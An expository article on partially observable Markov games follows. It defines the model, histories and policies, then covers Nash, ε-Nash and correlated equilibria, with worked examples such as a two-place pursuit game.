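# Nash equilibrium in partially observable Markov games: definition, approximation and the difficulty of computing it

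## What is a partially observable Markov game?

A partially observable Markov game (POMG) is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, called players, who act over a series of steps in a shared world whose state none of them fully sees. Each player receives private observations, chooses actions based on them and collects their own rewards. Poker is an example, since nobody sees the other players' cards. Another is a team of robots with noisy cameras that point in different directions. Many authors call the same model a partially observable stochastic game (POSG).

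Partially observable Markov games combine two older lines of work. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced games in which the players' actions change the state of the world from one step to the next, and all the players see that state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game. Operations researchers studied a single decision-maker who cannot see the state. Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, combined the two and gave the first exact dynamic-programming algorithm for planning in partially observable stochastic games (POSGs), which means computing how to behave from a known description of the world.

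The definition has many parts and is easiest to understand by starting with one player who sees everything, then adding the complications one at a time.

### One player who sees the state

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a transition kernel $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which is the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. If earlier events also matter, the modeller has to include them in the state.

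*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a three-cell corridor as a small example. Each step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place, and entering the last cell earns a reward of 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The value $V$ of walking right from the middle cell satisfies $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9\,V$, so $V \approx 0.976$. The value from the first cell is about 0.857.

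The factor of 0.9 is a discount factor, usually written $\gamma$. Discounting is one of two common ways to add up rewards. The other is to fix a horizon $H$, the number of steps in one play, and take the plain sum. Discounting by $\gamma$ is the same as letting play continue after each step with probability $\gamma$ and end otherwise (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*). Shapley's original games had such a chance of stopping at every step (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). With a fixed horizon, the best action usually depends on how many steps remain, whereas a discounted MDP always has an optimal rule that does not depend on the time step.

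### Several players who see the state

A Markov game, which Shapley called a stochastic game, has $n$ players. At every step, all players see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. The transition kernel depends on the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and each player $i$ has its own reward function $r_i$.

Unlike an MDP, a Markov game generally has no best policy for player $i$, because how well player $i$ does depends on what everybody else does. But if all the other players commit to fixed rules that depend only on the current state, player $i$ faces an ordinary MDP, whose transition probabilities are averages over the others' actions. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this stops being true as soon as the others change their rules during play or training, as happens when several learning programs train against one another.

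### One player who does not see the state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a one-player MDP in which the player sees an observation $o$ instead of the state $s$. It adds to the MDP a set of observations $O$ and an observation kernel $Z(o \mid s)$, the probability of observing $o$ when the state is $s$.

Acting on the latest observation alone works badly, because many different situations can look the same. The player needs memory. What should the memory hold? For a single player there is a complete answer: a belief, meaning a probability distribution $b$ over the states given everything the player has seen and done. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the belief $b$ into

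$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each next state before the observation is taken into account. The factor $Z(o \mid s')$ weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row, where the third cell is a goal that the player recognises on arrival and the other three look identical. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1, and a player who would hit a wall stays put. Suppose the player starts with belief $(1/3,\, 1/3,\, 0,\, 1/3)$, moves east and does not see the goal. The new belief is $(0.10,\, 0.45,\, 0,\, 0.45)$. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, it is $(0.100,\, 0.164,\,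 0,\, 0.736)$. The player is now fairly sure of having started east of the goal, because a player who started west of it would probably have reached it by now.

The belief $b$ is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the player knows it, no further detail about the past helps to predict the state or earn more reward. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, though there is a continuum of beliefs even when $S$ has only two elements. With more than one player, the formula is no longer enough, because inferring the state also requires guessing the other players' policies.

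### The full model

A POMG has both complications at once. With a finite horizon, it consists of

- players $i = 1, \dots, n$ and a horizon $H$;
- a set of states $S$;
- for each player, a set of actions $A_i$ and a set of observations $O_i$;
- an initial distribution $\mu$ over states;
- a transition kernel $P_h(s' \mid s, a)$ for each step $h$, where $a$ is the joint action;
- an observation kernel $Z_h(o \mid s)$ for each step, where $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ is the joint observation;
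- a reward function $r_{i,h}(s, a)$ for each player and step.

The first state $s_1$ comes from $\mu$. Each step $h$ then runs in a fixed order:

1. The joint observation $o_h$ comes from $Z_h(\cdot \mid s_h)$, and player $i$ sees only the component $o_{i,h}$.
2. All players choose their actions simultaneously.
3. Each player $i$ earns $r_{i,h}(s_h, a_h)$.
4. The next state $s_{h+1}$ comes from $P_h(\cdot \mid s_h, a_h)$.

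The game ends after step $H$. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the infinite-horizon version, which replaces $H$ with a discount factor $\gamma < 1$.

The observation kernel generates all the players' observations jointly, so their errors can be correlated. For example, two robots in the same fog might both misread the same landmark.

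Papers differ in two conventions. One is the timing of observations. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in an early version of the 2004 planning paper, use a single kernel $P(s', o \mid s, a)$, so observations arrive after the action and can depend on it. The difference is mostly a matter of formulation, since a larger state space can accommodate such variations, as Kaelbling and colleagues note for POMDPs. For instance, the modeller can let players see each other's last moves by storing those moves in the state.

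*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) lets the reward depend on the state and the joint action, as above. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) instead writes it as $r_{i,h}(o_{i,h})$, a function of the player's own observation, which assumes that players always know their rewards. Under the first definition, a player can finish the game without knowing what rewards they received. If a player does see a reward, it is evidence about the state, and it must be included in the player's observations for the player to use it.

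### Histories, policies and returns

Player $i$'s history at step $h$ is everything that player has observed and done so far:

$$\tau_{i,h} = (o_{i,1}, a_{i,1}, o_{i,2}, a_{i,2}, \dots, o_{i,h}).$$

*NashDreamer* (2026), which presents a learning method for two-player games of this kind, distinguishes the history of the game (the full sequence of states and joint actions) from each player's own action-observation history. No player observes the full sequence, so each player's choices can depend only on that player's own history.

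A policy $\pi_i$ assigns to each history of player $i$ a probability distribution over $A_i$. If the observation and action sets are finite, the policy is a table with one row per history. With two observations and two actions, the table has 2 rows for step 1, 8 for step 2 and 524,288 for step 10.

Players can also randomise by picking a complete deterministic policy at random before play begins and then sticking to it. Liu and colleagues define a policy this way, as a function that takes the history and a random seed fixed at the start, and returns an action. Garrido-Merchán cites Kuhn's theorem of 1953, which shows that under perfect recall, where a player never forgets their own earlier observations or actions, either kind of randomisation can reproduce the outcomes of the other against any opponents. Policies that use the whole history have perfect recall, but the equivalence can fail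 for policies that don't, such as one that uses only the last ten observations.

The joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ is a product policy when every player has an independent seed. A common seed lets the players correlate their actions in ways that no product policy allows.

The expected return of player $i$ under the joint policy $\pi$ is

$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_{i,h}(s_h, a_h) \right],$$

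where the expectation averages over the initial state, the transitions, the observations and the players' own randomisation. In the discounted version the sum runs forever and the reward at step $h$ carries the weight $\gamma^{h-1}$.

### Familiar games as special cases

A POMG with one player ($n = 1$) is a POMDP, and a POMG in which every player observes the state exactly is a Markov game. Other restrictions give models that have their own literatures.

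A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, is a POMG in which all players receive the same reward, so $r_1 = \dots = r_n$. Their interests never conflict, and the difficulty lies entirely in coordinating with partial information. Bernstein and colleagues tested their algorithm on a Dec-POMDP in which two radio nodes share a channel. A message gets through only if exactly one node transmits, and each node learns about collisions from a noisy signal. When both message buffers start full, the best pair of policies achieves an average total reward of 3.89 over four steps, out of a possible 4.

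A zero-sum POMG has two players with opposed rewards, so $r_1 + r_2 = 0$. Liu and Zhang use $r_1 + r_2 = 1$ instead, to keep all rewards between 0 and 1. This constant offset does not change either player's preferences.

Game theorists usually describe poker as an extensive-form game, which is a tree whose nodes are positions and whose branches are moves by a player or by chance. An information set groups the positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. The tree becomes a POMG if the nodes are the states, the player to move observes the information set, and everyone else has a single dummy action. Kuhn poker, a toy game with a three-card deck and at most one bet, is an example. The state holds both players' cards and the betting so far, $\mu$ is the distribution of the random deal, and each player observes their own card and the betting. A hand lasts at most three moves, so $H = 3$.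 Each player has six information sets, one for each combination of their own card and the betting they can see when it is their turn.

A finite-horizon POMG can also be translated into an extensive-form game. The game tree contains every possible course of play, and simultaneous moves become sequential moves that later players cannot see. Garrido-Merchán concludes that the two formalisms are equally expressive, and *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) gives a similar equivalence for a large class of "well-behaved" extensive-form games. Liu and colleagues, however, call extensive-form games a special case of POMGs. This apparent disagreement is about size, which matters for computation. A state that play can reach along a million different paths is one state in a POMG but a million nodes in a tree.

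In a Bayesian game, each player learns a private fact, or type, and everyone then acts once. This is a POMG with $H = 1$ in which the types are the observations. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two rescuers look for a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8 and enters one door. Their shared score is 10 if both find the victim and −10 if both enter the empty room, and they lose points if they split up. When splitting up loses them 2 points, both should follow their signals, for an expected score of 5.36. When it loses them 20, following the signals yields an expected −0.4, so they do better to ignore the signals and agree on a door beforehand, which yields 0. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, so the penalty for splitting up determines whether the rescuers should use them.

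Researchers have also used Bayesian games to approximate longer games. *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs* (Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues, 2004) approximates a POMG for a robot team as a series of small Bayesian games, using a heuristic to estimate the value of later play.

Some papers also restrict the kernels in ways the general definition does not. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026), each player has a separate state that the others' actions cannot affect, and the players interact only through their rewards. The games in *NashDreamer* have two players, who could reconstruct exactly what had happened if they pooled their histories.

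### When the sets are continuous

So far $P$, $Z$ and $\pi_i$ could all be tables of numbers. If a state is a position in the plane, or an action is a steering angle, a table would need uncountably many rows. The tuple has the same components, but $P$, $Z$ and $\pi_i$ become general probability kernels. For each state $s$ and joint action $a$, $P_h(\cdot \mid s, a)$ is a probability measure, which gives the probability that the next state lands in a region $B$. For each $B$, this probability must be a measurable function of $(s, a)$ so that it can be integrated. Sums become integrals, and the rewards must be measurable too. If the rewards are also bounded, the expected return exists and is finite.

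Policies change in the same way. *Nonstationary Stochastic Games* (1984), which treats general state and action spaces, defines a strategy as a sequence of transition probabilities, one for each step, from histories to distributions over actions. In a POMG, a player's policy uses that player's own history. Policies must be measurable, which rules out those so irregular that $V_i(\pi)$ would be undefined.

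Bayes' rule needs a repair as well. Suppose a sensor reports a position plus bell-curve noise. Any exact reading has probability zero, so the fraction in the belief formula becomes zero divided by zero. If the observation kernel has a density $z(o \mid s)$, as it does here, the density can take the place of the probability:

$$b'(B) = \frac{\int_B z(o \mid s') \int_S P(ds' \mid s, a)\, b(ds)}{\int_S z(o \mid s') \int_S P(ds' \mid s, a)\, b(ds)}.$$

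The same predict-and-reweight calculation as before updates the belief, but the belief is now a distribution over a continuum, which a finite list of numbers generally cannot describe.

### A pursuit game

A small zero-sum POMG illustrates most of these ideas. An evader secretly moves to one of two places, L or R. A pursuer receives a signal of the evader's location that is correct with probability 0.8, and then searches one place. Catching the evader at L transfers 2 from the evader to the pursuer, and catching it at R transfers 1. If the pursuer searches the wrong place, both players get 0.

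Written out as a POMG, the game has horizon $H = 2$:

| Part of the model | In the pursuit game |
|---|---|
| Players | 1 is the evader, 2 is the pursuer |
| States | start, L, R |
| Initial distribution $\mu$ | start, with probability 1 |
| Actions at step 1 | evader: L or R; pursuer: wait |
| Actions at step 2 | evader: wait; pursuer: search L or search R |
| Transition | from start to the place the evader chose |
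| Observations at step 1 | blank for both |
| Observations at step 2 | evader: blank; pursuer: signal $\ell$ or $r$ |
| Observation kernel | $Z_2(\ell \mid L) = Z_2(r \mid R) = 0.8$ |
| Pursuer's reward at step 2 | 2 for searching L in state L, 1 for searching R in state R, otherwise 0 |
| Evader's reward | minus the pursuer's reward |

Waiting is a dummy action, included only because every player in the model must act at every step. The evader needs no observation at step 2 because, with perfect recall, it already remembers the place.

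The evader has one real decision, so a single number describes the evader's policy: the probability $p$ of moving to L. The pursuer decides after one of two histories, (blank, wait, $\ell$) or (blank, wait, $r$). Let $x$ be the probability of searching L after $\ell$, and $y$ the probability of searching L after $r$. The pursuer's expected return is

$$V_2 = 2p\,(0.8x + 0.2y) + (1-p)\,\bigl(0.2(1-x) + 0.8(1-y)\bigr),$$

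and the evader's is $V_1 = -V_2$. The first term covers an evader at L, where the signal is $\ell$ four times in five and a catch is worth 2. The second covers an evader at R.

If a coin toss placed the evader, the pursuer would face a single-agent, one-step POMDP. Its belief after $\ell$ would be 0.8 on L, and searching L would be the obvious choice. Here, however, the evader picks $p$, and the pursuer does not see it. If the evader chooses evenly and the pursuer always follows the signal, then $p = 0.5$, $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. The pursuer expects to gain $0.5 \times 1.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$, and the evader expects to lose the same amount.

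## When is a set of history-dependent policies an approximate Nash equilibrium?

In the pursuit game, an evader who picks L or R evenly loses 1.2 on average to a pursuer who always follows the signal. The evader would lose only 0.8 by always moving to R, since a catch there is worth 1 and the signal is correct four times in five. But a pursuer who knew this would ignore the signal and always search R, and the evader would then do better at L. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own policy, and an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by doing so.

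The exact definition depends on what counts as a policy and on which changes of policy a player may consider.

### Deterministic, mixed and behavioural policies

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each history. The evader has two, L and R. The pursuer has four, one for each way of responding to the two signals. The table shows how much the evader pays the pursuer on average.

| Pursuer's policy | Evader at L | Evader at R |
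|---|---|---|
| Always search L | 2 | 0 |
| Follow the signal | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Always search R | 0 | 1 |

In each of the eight combinations, at least one player would gain by switching. So no pair of deterministic policies is a Nash equilibrium, and the players have to randomise.

The two ways of randomising from the previous section are called mixed and behavioural policies. Under a mixed policy, the player draws a complete deterministic policy before play begins. For example, the pursuer might follow the signal with probability 5/9 and always search R with probability 4/9. Under a behavioural policy, the player draws a new action at each history. For example, the pursuer might search R after $r$, and search L with probability 5/9 after $\ell$. Against any evader, these two example policies produce the same distribution over courses of play.

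A behavioural policy takes far fewer numbers to specify than a mixed policy. In Kuhn poker, the first player has two options at each of six information sets (Farina, 2024, *Foundations of extensive-form games*). A behavioural policy therefore consists of six probabilities, while a mixed policy is a distribution over $2^6 = 64$ deterministic policies. In a POMG with two observations, two actions and ten steps, a player has 699,050 histories, each requiring one probability in a behavioural policy, and the number of deterministic policies has more than 210,000 digits.

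By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall can do as well with behavioural policies as with mixed strategies. Foo and Schipper (2025) include the converse, stating that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural policy.

A simple formula converts a mixed policy into a behavioural one. Let $m$ be a mixed policy and $\tau = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_h)$ one of the player's histories. Write $M(\tau)$ for the total probability that $m$ gives to deterministic policies that choose $a_1, \dots, a_{h-1}$ in response to those observations. Write $M(\tau, a)$ for the probability of those that also choose $a$ at $\tau$. The equivalent behavioural policy is

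$$\pi_i(a \mid \tau) = \frac{M(\tau, a)}{M(\tau)}.$$

If $M(\tau) = 0$, the player never reaches $\tau$ and any distribution will do.

When the players randomise independently, the probability of a complete course of play is a product of one factor for chance and one for each player. Under the behavioural policy, player $i$'s factor is the product of the ratios above, one for each step. The numerator at each step equals the denominator at the next, because a new observation does not change which deterministic policies fit the player's past actions. Everything therefore cancels except the last numerator, which is player $i$'s factor under the mixed policy. Each course of play has the same probability under both policies, whatever the other players do, so every player's expected return is also the same.

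The formula conditions on the player's own past actions, so the player must remember them. Suppose a player presses left or right twice, and wins 1 if the two presses match each other and differ from an opponent's secret guess. The mixed policy "left twice or right twice, with equal probability" wins half the time. A player who remembers the first press can get the same result with a behavioural policy, by choosing the first press at random and then repeating it. A player who forgets the first press has to draw the second one independently, and can guarantee a win only a quarter of the time.

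The opposite conversion is easier and does not need perfect recall. The player draws an action for every possible history in advance. This works because the history grows at every step, so each history can occur at most once in a play.

With continuous observations or actions, the set of all deterministic policies is so large that there is no natural way to define a probability distribution over it. Robert Aumann got around this in 1964 by having the player draw a random number and choose each action as a measurable function of that number and the history. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) adapts this idea by giving a player one random number between 0 and 1 for each decision. Under a mixed strategy, every decision may depend on all of the player's numbers, whereas under a behavioural strategy it may depend only on its own number.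 The paper proves both directions of Kuhn's theorem for continuous action sets, so an author who assumes perfect recall can use either form.

### Best responses and Nash equilibria

Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except player $i$. A best response to $\pi_{-i}$ is a policy that achieves

$$V_i^{\dagger}(\pi_{-i}) = \max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}),$$

where the maximum runs over all policies that use player $i$'s own history. In an infinite game there may be no maximum, and a supremum replaces it.

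When the other players' policies are fixed, those players are part of the environment, so player $i$ faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes their histories as well as $s_h$. Player $i$ can then work backwards from the last step, choosing the best action for each of its own histories. This never requires randomising, so some best response is always deterministic, as Liu and colleagues note. Randomising is useful only because the opponents might respond to a predictable policy.

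A Nash equilibrium is a product policy $\pi$ with $V_i^{\dagger}(\pi_{-i}) = V_i(\pi)$ for every player $i$, so that everyone is already playing a best response. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a product policy with

$$V_i^{\dagger}(\pi_{-i}) \le V_i(\pi) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

Two numbers measure how far a product policy is from meeting the exact condition:

$$\text{NE-gap}(\pi) = \max_i \left( V_i^{\dagger}(\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \right), \qquad \text{Expl}(\pi) = \sum_i \left( V_i^{\dagger}(\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \right).$$

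The NE-gap is the largest gain available to any one player, so it is the smallest ε for which $\pi$ is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Exploitability is the sum of all the players' gains. No gain is negative, since a player can always keep the current policy, and therefore

$$\text{NE-gap}(\pi) \le \text{Expl}(\pi) \le n \cdot \text{NE-gap}(\pi).$$

Both are zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) calls the sum "exploitability", while *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) calls it the regret of a strategy profile. Some papers also divide the sum by the number of players, so published numbers may not be directly comparable.

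### Solving the pursuit game

Recall that $p$ is the probability that the evader moves to L, and that $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities that the pursuer searches L after $\ell$ and after $r$. Collecting terms in the pursuer's return gives

$$V_2 = (1-p) + (1.8p - 0.2)\,x + (1.2p - 0.8)\,y.$$

The signs of the two brackets determine the pursuer's best response. If $p < 1/9$, both are negative, and the pursuer should always search R. If $p > 2/3$, both are positive, and the pursuer should always search L. In between, it should follow the signal.

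The evader wants to minimize the pursuer's best-response value. That value is $1-p$ up to $p = 1/9$, then $0.8 + 0.8p$ up to $p = 2/3$, and $2p$ above that. It falls until $p = 1/9$ and then rises, so the evader should move to L with probability 1/9. The pursuer can then win at most 8/9 on average.

Against this evader, $1.2p - 0.8$ is negative, so $y = 0$ and the pursuer searches R after $r$. But $1.8p - 0.2$ is exactly zero, so every $x$ is equally good for the pursuer. What fixes $x$ is the evader's side. With $y = 0$,

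$$V_2 = (1 - 0.2x) + (1.8x - 1)\,p.$$

The evader does best by always moving to R if $x$ is above 5/9 and by always moving to L if $x$ is below 5/9. The evader is willing to mix only at $x = 5/9$, where the pursuer wins 8/9 on average whatever the evader does.

The evader can keep any pursuer's expected payoff at or below 8/9, and the pursuer can guarantee at least 8/9, so the value of the game is 8/9. The two policies form its only Nash equilibrium.

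It may seem odd that the pursuer disregards the signal $\ell$ almost half the time, when the signal is right four times in five. But this evader is rarely at L, and most $\ell$ signals are therefore false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the pursuer's belief in L after $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\tfrac19 \times 0.8}{\tfrac19 \times 0.8 + \tfrac89 \times 0.2} = \frac13.$$

Searching L wins 2 with probability 1/3, and searching R wins 1 with probability 2/3, so both have an expected payoff of 2/3. After $r$, the belief in L is 1/33, so searching R is clearly better.

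Let the evader keep $p = 1/9$, and let the pursuer follow the signal, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. The pursuer still wins 8/9 and cannot gain by changing its policy. The evader could move to R every time and lose only 4/5, a gain of $8/9 - 4/5 = 4/45 \approx 0.089$, so the pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 4/45$. The table compares it with some other pairs.

| Evader's probability of L | Pursuer | Evader's possible gain | Pursuer's possible gain | NE-gap | Exploitability |
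|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | always searches L | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1/2 | follows the signal | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1/9 | follows the signal | 0.089 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 1/9 | equilibrium policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What a small ε guarantees

The number ε has the same units as the rewards, so if every reward in the pursuit game were 100 times larger, the same pair of policies would have an NE-gap of about 8.9. It is therefore useful to compare the gap with the value of the game. Here the gap, 4/45, is a tenth of the value, 8/9.

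The horizon matters in the same way. If each reward is between 0 and 1, a player's return lies between 0 and $H$. In a one-step game, every product policy therefore satisfies $\varepsilon = 1$. In a thousand-step game, $\varepsilon = 1$ is a thousandth of the possible range. But a player who loses only 0.001 at each of those steps loses 1 in total. With discounting, returns go up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

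ε is an average over the whole game, so it can be small even when a player plays badly after rare histories. Suppose the pursuer's sensor gives a blank reading one time in a hundred. The players use their equilibrium policies, except that the pursuer searches L after a blank. Against an evader with $p = 1/9$, searching L wins 2/9 on average, while searching R would win 8/9. But fixing this mistake would raise the pursuer's expected return by only $0.01 \times 6/9 \approx 0.007$. The evader's possible gain is smaller, so the NE-gap is about 0.007.

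A Nash equilibrium doesn't directly restrict what a player does at a history that has probability zero, as long as no other player would profit from making that history occur. This permits threats that a player would not want to carry out, so economists have defined stricter equilibria to exclude them. One is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of the players' strategies together with a belief at every information set, including those that play never reaches. Each player must play as well as possible at each information set given the belief there, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule where it applies and a further consistency condition where it does not. Konicki and colleagues give an algorithm for finding such equilibria in two-player games. In a POMG, perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a much stronger requirement than a small NE-gap. Most theoretical work on POMGs aims only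 for a small NE-gap, partly because tolerating errors at rarely visited histories makes computation easier.

A small ε also doesn't mean that the policies are close to an exact equilibrium. With the signal-following pursuer, the NE-gap is 0.089, but the pursuer searches L after $\ell$ with probability 1 instead of 5/9. The difference can be larger when rewards are nearly tied. If a lone player chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0.999, always taking the smaller one is an ε-Nash equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, although the only exact equilibrium is to always take the larger one.

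One might hope to avoid this by making ε tiny. That does not work in general. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, reports a result that he and Kousha Etessami proved the year before. For every $n$, there is a three-player one-shot game whose description has length proportional to $n$, and which has an ε-Nash equilibrium with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{2^{2^{\Omega(n)}}}$$

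at a distance of almost 1 from every exact Nash equilibrium. Here $\Omega(n)$ stands for something that grows at least in proportion to $n$. When it reaches 10, ε is already about $10^{-308}$. Payoffs with $n$ digits cannot produce a direct near-tie anywhere near this close. One-shot games are POMGs with $H = 1$, so the result applies to POMGs as well. The converse is harmless: policies that are close enough to an exact equilibrium always have a small NE-gap.

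A large distance from any exact equilibrium is a serious problem when the goal is to predict what players at an exact equilibrium would do, but it may not matter when the goal is a policy that performs well, particularly in two-player zero-sum games.

In those games, a small ε limits how much a player can lose against any opponent. Suppose player 1 could guarantee a return of $v$ by playing optimally, where $v$ is the value of the game to player 1. If player 1 instead uses $\pi_1$, the worst possible opponent holds player 1 to $-V_2^{\dagger}(\pi_1)$. Player 2's policy $\pi_2$ cannot keep player 1's best-response value below $v$, so $v \le V_1^{\dagger}(\pi_2)$. Since $V_1(\pi) + V_2(\pi) = 0$, it follows that

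$$v - \left(-V_2^{\dagger}(\pi_1)\right) \le V_1^{\dagger}(\pi_2) + V_2^{\dagger}(\pi_1) = \text{Expl}(\pi) \le 2\varepsilon.$$

The shortfall is at most the exploitability, and the same argument works for player 2. In the pursuit game, a pursuer who always follows the signal wins at least 0.8 against any evader, which is 4/45 below the game's value. This guarantee holds even if the opponent is irrational or doesn't know the rules.

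In general-sum games there is no such guarantee. For example, suppose two robots meet at a narrow doorway and each must go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes gets 2 and the one that waits gets 1. Each gets 0 if both wait and −1 if both go and collide. "Robot A goes, robot B waits" is an exact Nash equilibrium, and so is the reverse. Robot A expects 2 in the first equilibrium but gets −1 if robot B also goes, which robot B may do because it is playing its part in the other equilibrium. This mismatch cannot occur in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium policy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy of the other.

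Even when all players have the same rewards, an exact equilibrium can be worse than what they could achieve together. In the rescue game with the 20-point penalty for splitting up, two rescuers who follow their signals have an expected score of −0.4. Neither can improve on this alone, since a rescuer who ignored the signal would end up in a different room from the partner more often. The policies are therefore an exact Nash equilibrium, with a NE-gap of zero. If both rescuers always go left, that is also an equilibrium, and its expected score is 0. The NE-gap doesn't reflect this better option because it measures only what one player can gain by deviating alone, and both rescuers would have to change their policies to reach it. In a Dec-POMDP, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, as Liu and Zhang point out, but an algorithm that finds some Nash equilibrium may find a poor one.

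### Correlated equilibria

The doorway robots have a third Nash equilibrium, in which each goes with probability 1/2. It treats them equally, but they collide a quarter of the time, and each has an expected payoff of only 0.5. A traffic light that signals one robot to go and the other to wait, choosing each robot to go with equal probability, would raise both expected payoffs to 1.5. Neither robot would gain by disobeying, because its own signal implies that the other has received the opposite one.

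This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the robots' actions depend on a shared random signal and are not independent. It is a correlated equilibrium: a joint policy, possibly with shared randomness, from which no player gains by changing their response to the recommendations they receive. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires less. It compares following the recommendations only with ignoring them from the start:

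$$V_i^{\dagger}(\pi_{-i}) \le V_i(\pi) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

This is the same as the condition for a Nash equilibrium, except that $\pi$ need not be a product policy. The deviating player commits to a new policy without seeing the signal, while the other players continue to use the signal.

Adding a third action, stalling, shows how weak the coarse version can be. A robot that stalls always earns −1, and its stalling affects the other robot just as waiting does. A faulty traffic light signals both robots to stall one time in ten and works normally the rest of the time. Obeying it gives each robot an expected reward of $0.9 \times 1.5 - 0.1 = 1.25$. A robot that ignores the light can expect at most 0.65, by always going. So obeying the light is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the light sometimes signals both robots to do something pointless. Obeying is not a correlated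 equilibrium, because a robot would gain by going when the light signals it to stall.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In games that last several steps, "correlated equilibrium" has more than one meaning. Liu and colleagues let the deviating player replace an entire deterministic policy with another, so the change at any step may depend on the recommendations for the whole game. Liu and Zhang let the player swap the recommended action at each step, based only on that recommendation and the player's current information. Liu and Zhang's version is easier to satisfy because it allows fewer deviations.

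In a two-player zero-sum game, removing the shared signal from an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium leaves an approximate Nash equilibrium. Suppose $\pi$ is an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains more than ε by ignoring the signal. Adding the two players' conditions gives $V_1^{\dagger}(\pi_2) + V_2^{\dagger}(\pi_1) \le 2\varepsilon$, because their returns under $\pi$ cancel. The left side is the exploitability of the product policy in which each player keeps their own part of $\pi$ but randomises independently, so this product policy is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. With general rewards the returns need not cancel, and the argument fails. If the doorway robots lose their working traffic light and each goes half the time, they do reach their third Nash equilibrium, but only because of their particular payoffs.

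### Which deviations count

All of these definitions compare a policy with a set of alternatives. For a Nash equilibrium, this set has so far contained every policy that uses the player's own history. Many papers use a smaller set, which can make the equilibrium much weaker.

Suppose the pursuer may not use the signal and has to search L with the same probability $q$ after both readings. Its return becomes

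$$V_2 = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Each player makes the other indifferent when the evader chooses $p = 1/3$ and the pursuer chooses $q = 1/3$, which gives a value of 2/3. Among policies that ignore the signal, this pair is an exact Nash equilibrium, with an NE-gap of zero. But a pursuer who follows the signal wins about 1.07 against $p = 1/3$, a gain of 0.4. The pair's NE-gap in the full game is therefore 0.4, more than four times that of the signal-following pair above.

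In general, let $\Pi_i'$ be a restricted set of policies for each player. The gap relative to these sets satisfies

$$\max_i \left( \max_{\pi_i' \in \Pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \right) \le \text{NE-gap}(\pi),$$

because removing alternatives can only lower the maximum. A small number on the left says nothing about the number on the right unless there is a separate argument that the removed policies would not help. The same caution applies when researchers estimate exploitability with a learned best response, which may also miss the most profitable deviation.

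The policies that players use can be more restricted than the policies they are tested against. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, players use only a window of recent observations and actions, but the definition of an ε-Nash equilibrium still allows deviations that use the entire history, so the paper claims an approximate equilibrium of the full game. The restriction makes the policies easier to learn, but the paper has to prove, under extra assumptions, that players lose little by ignoring the distant past.

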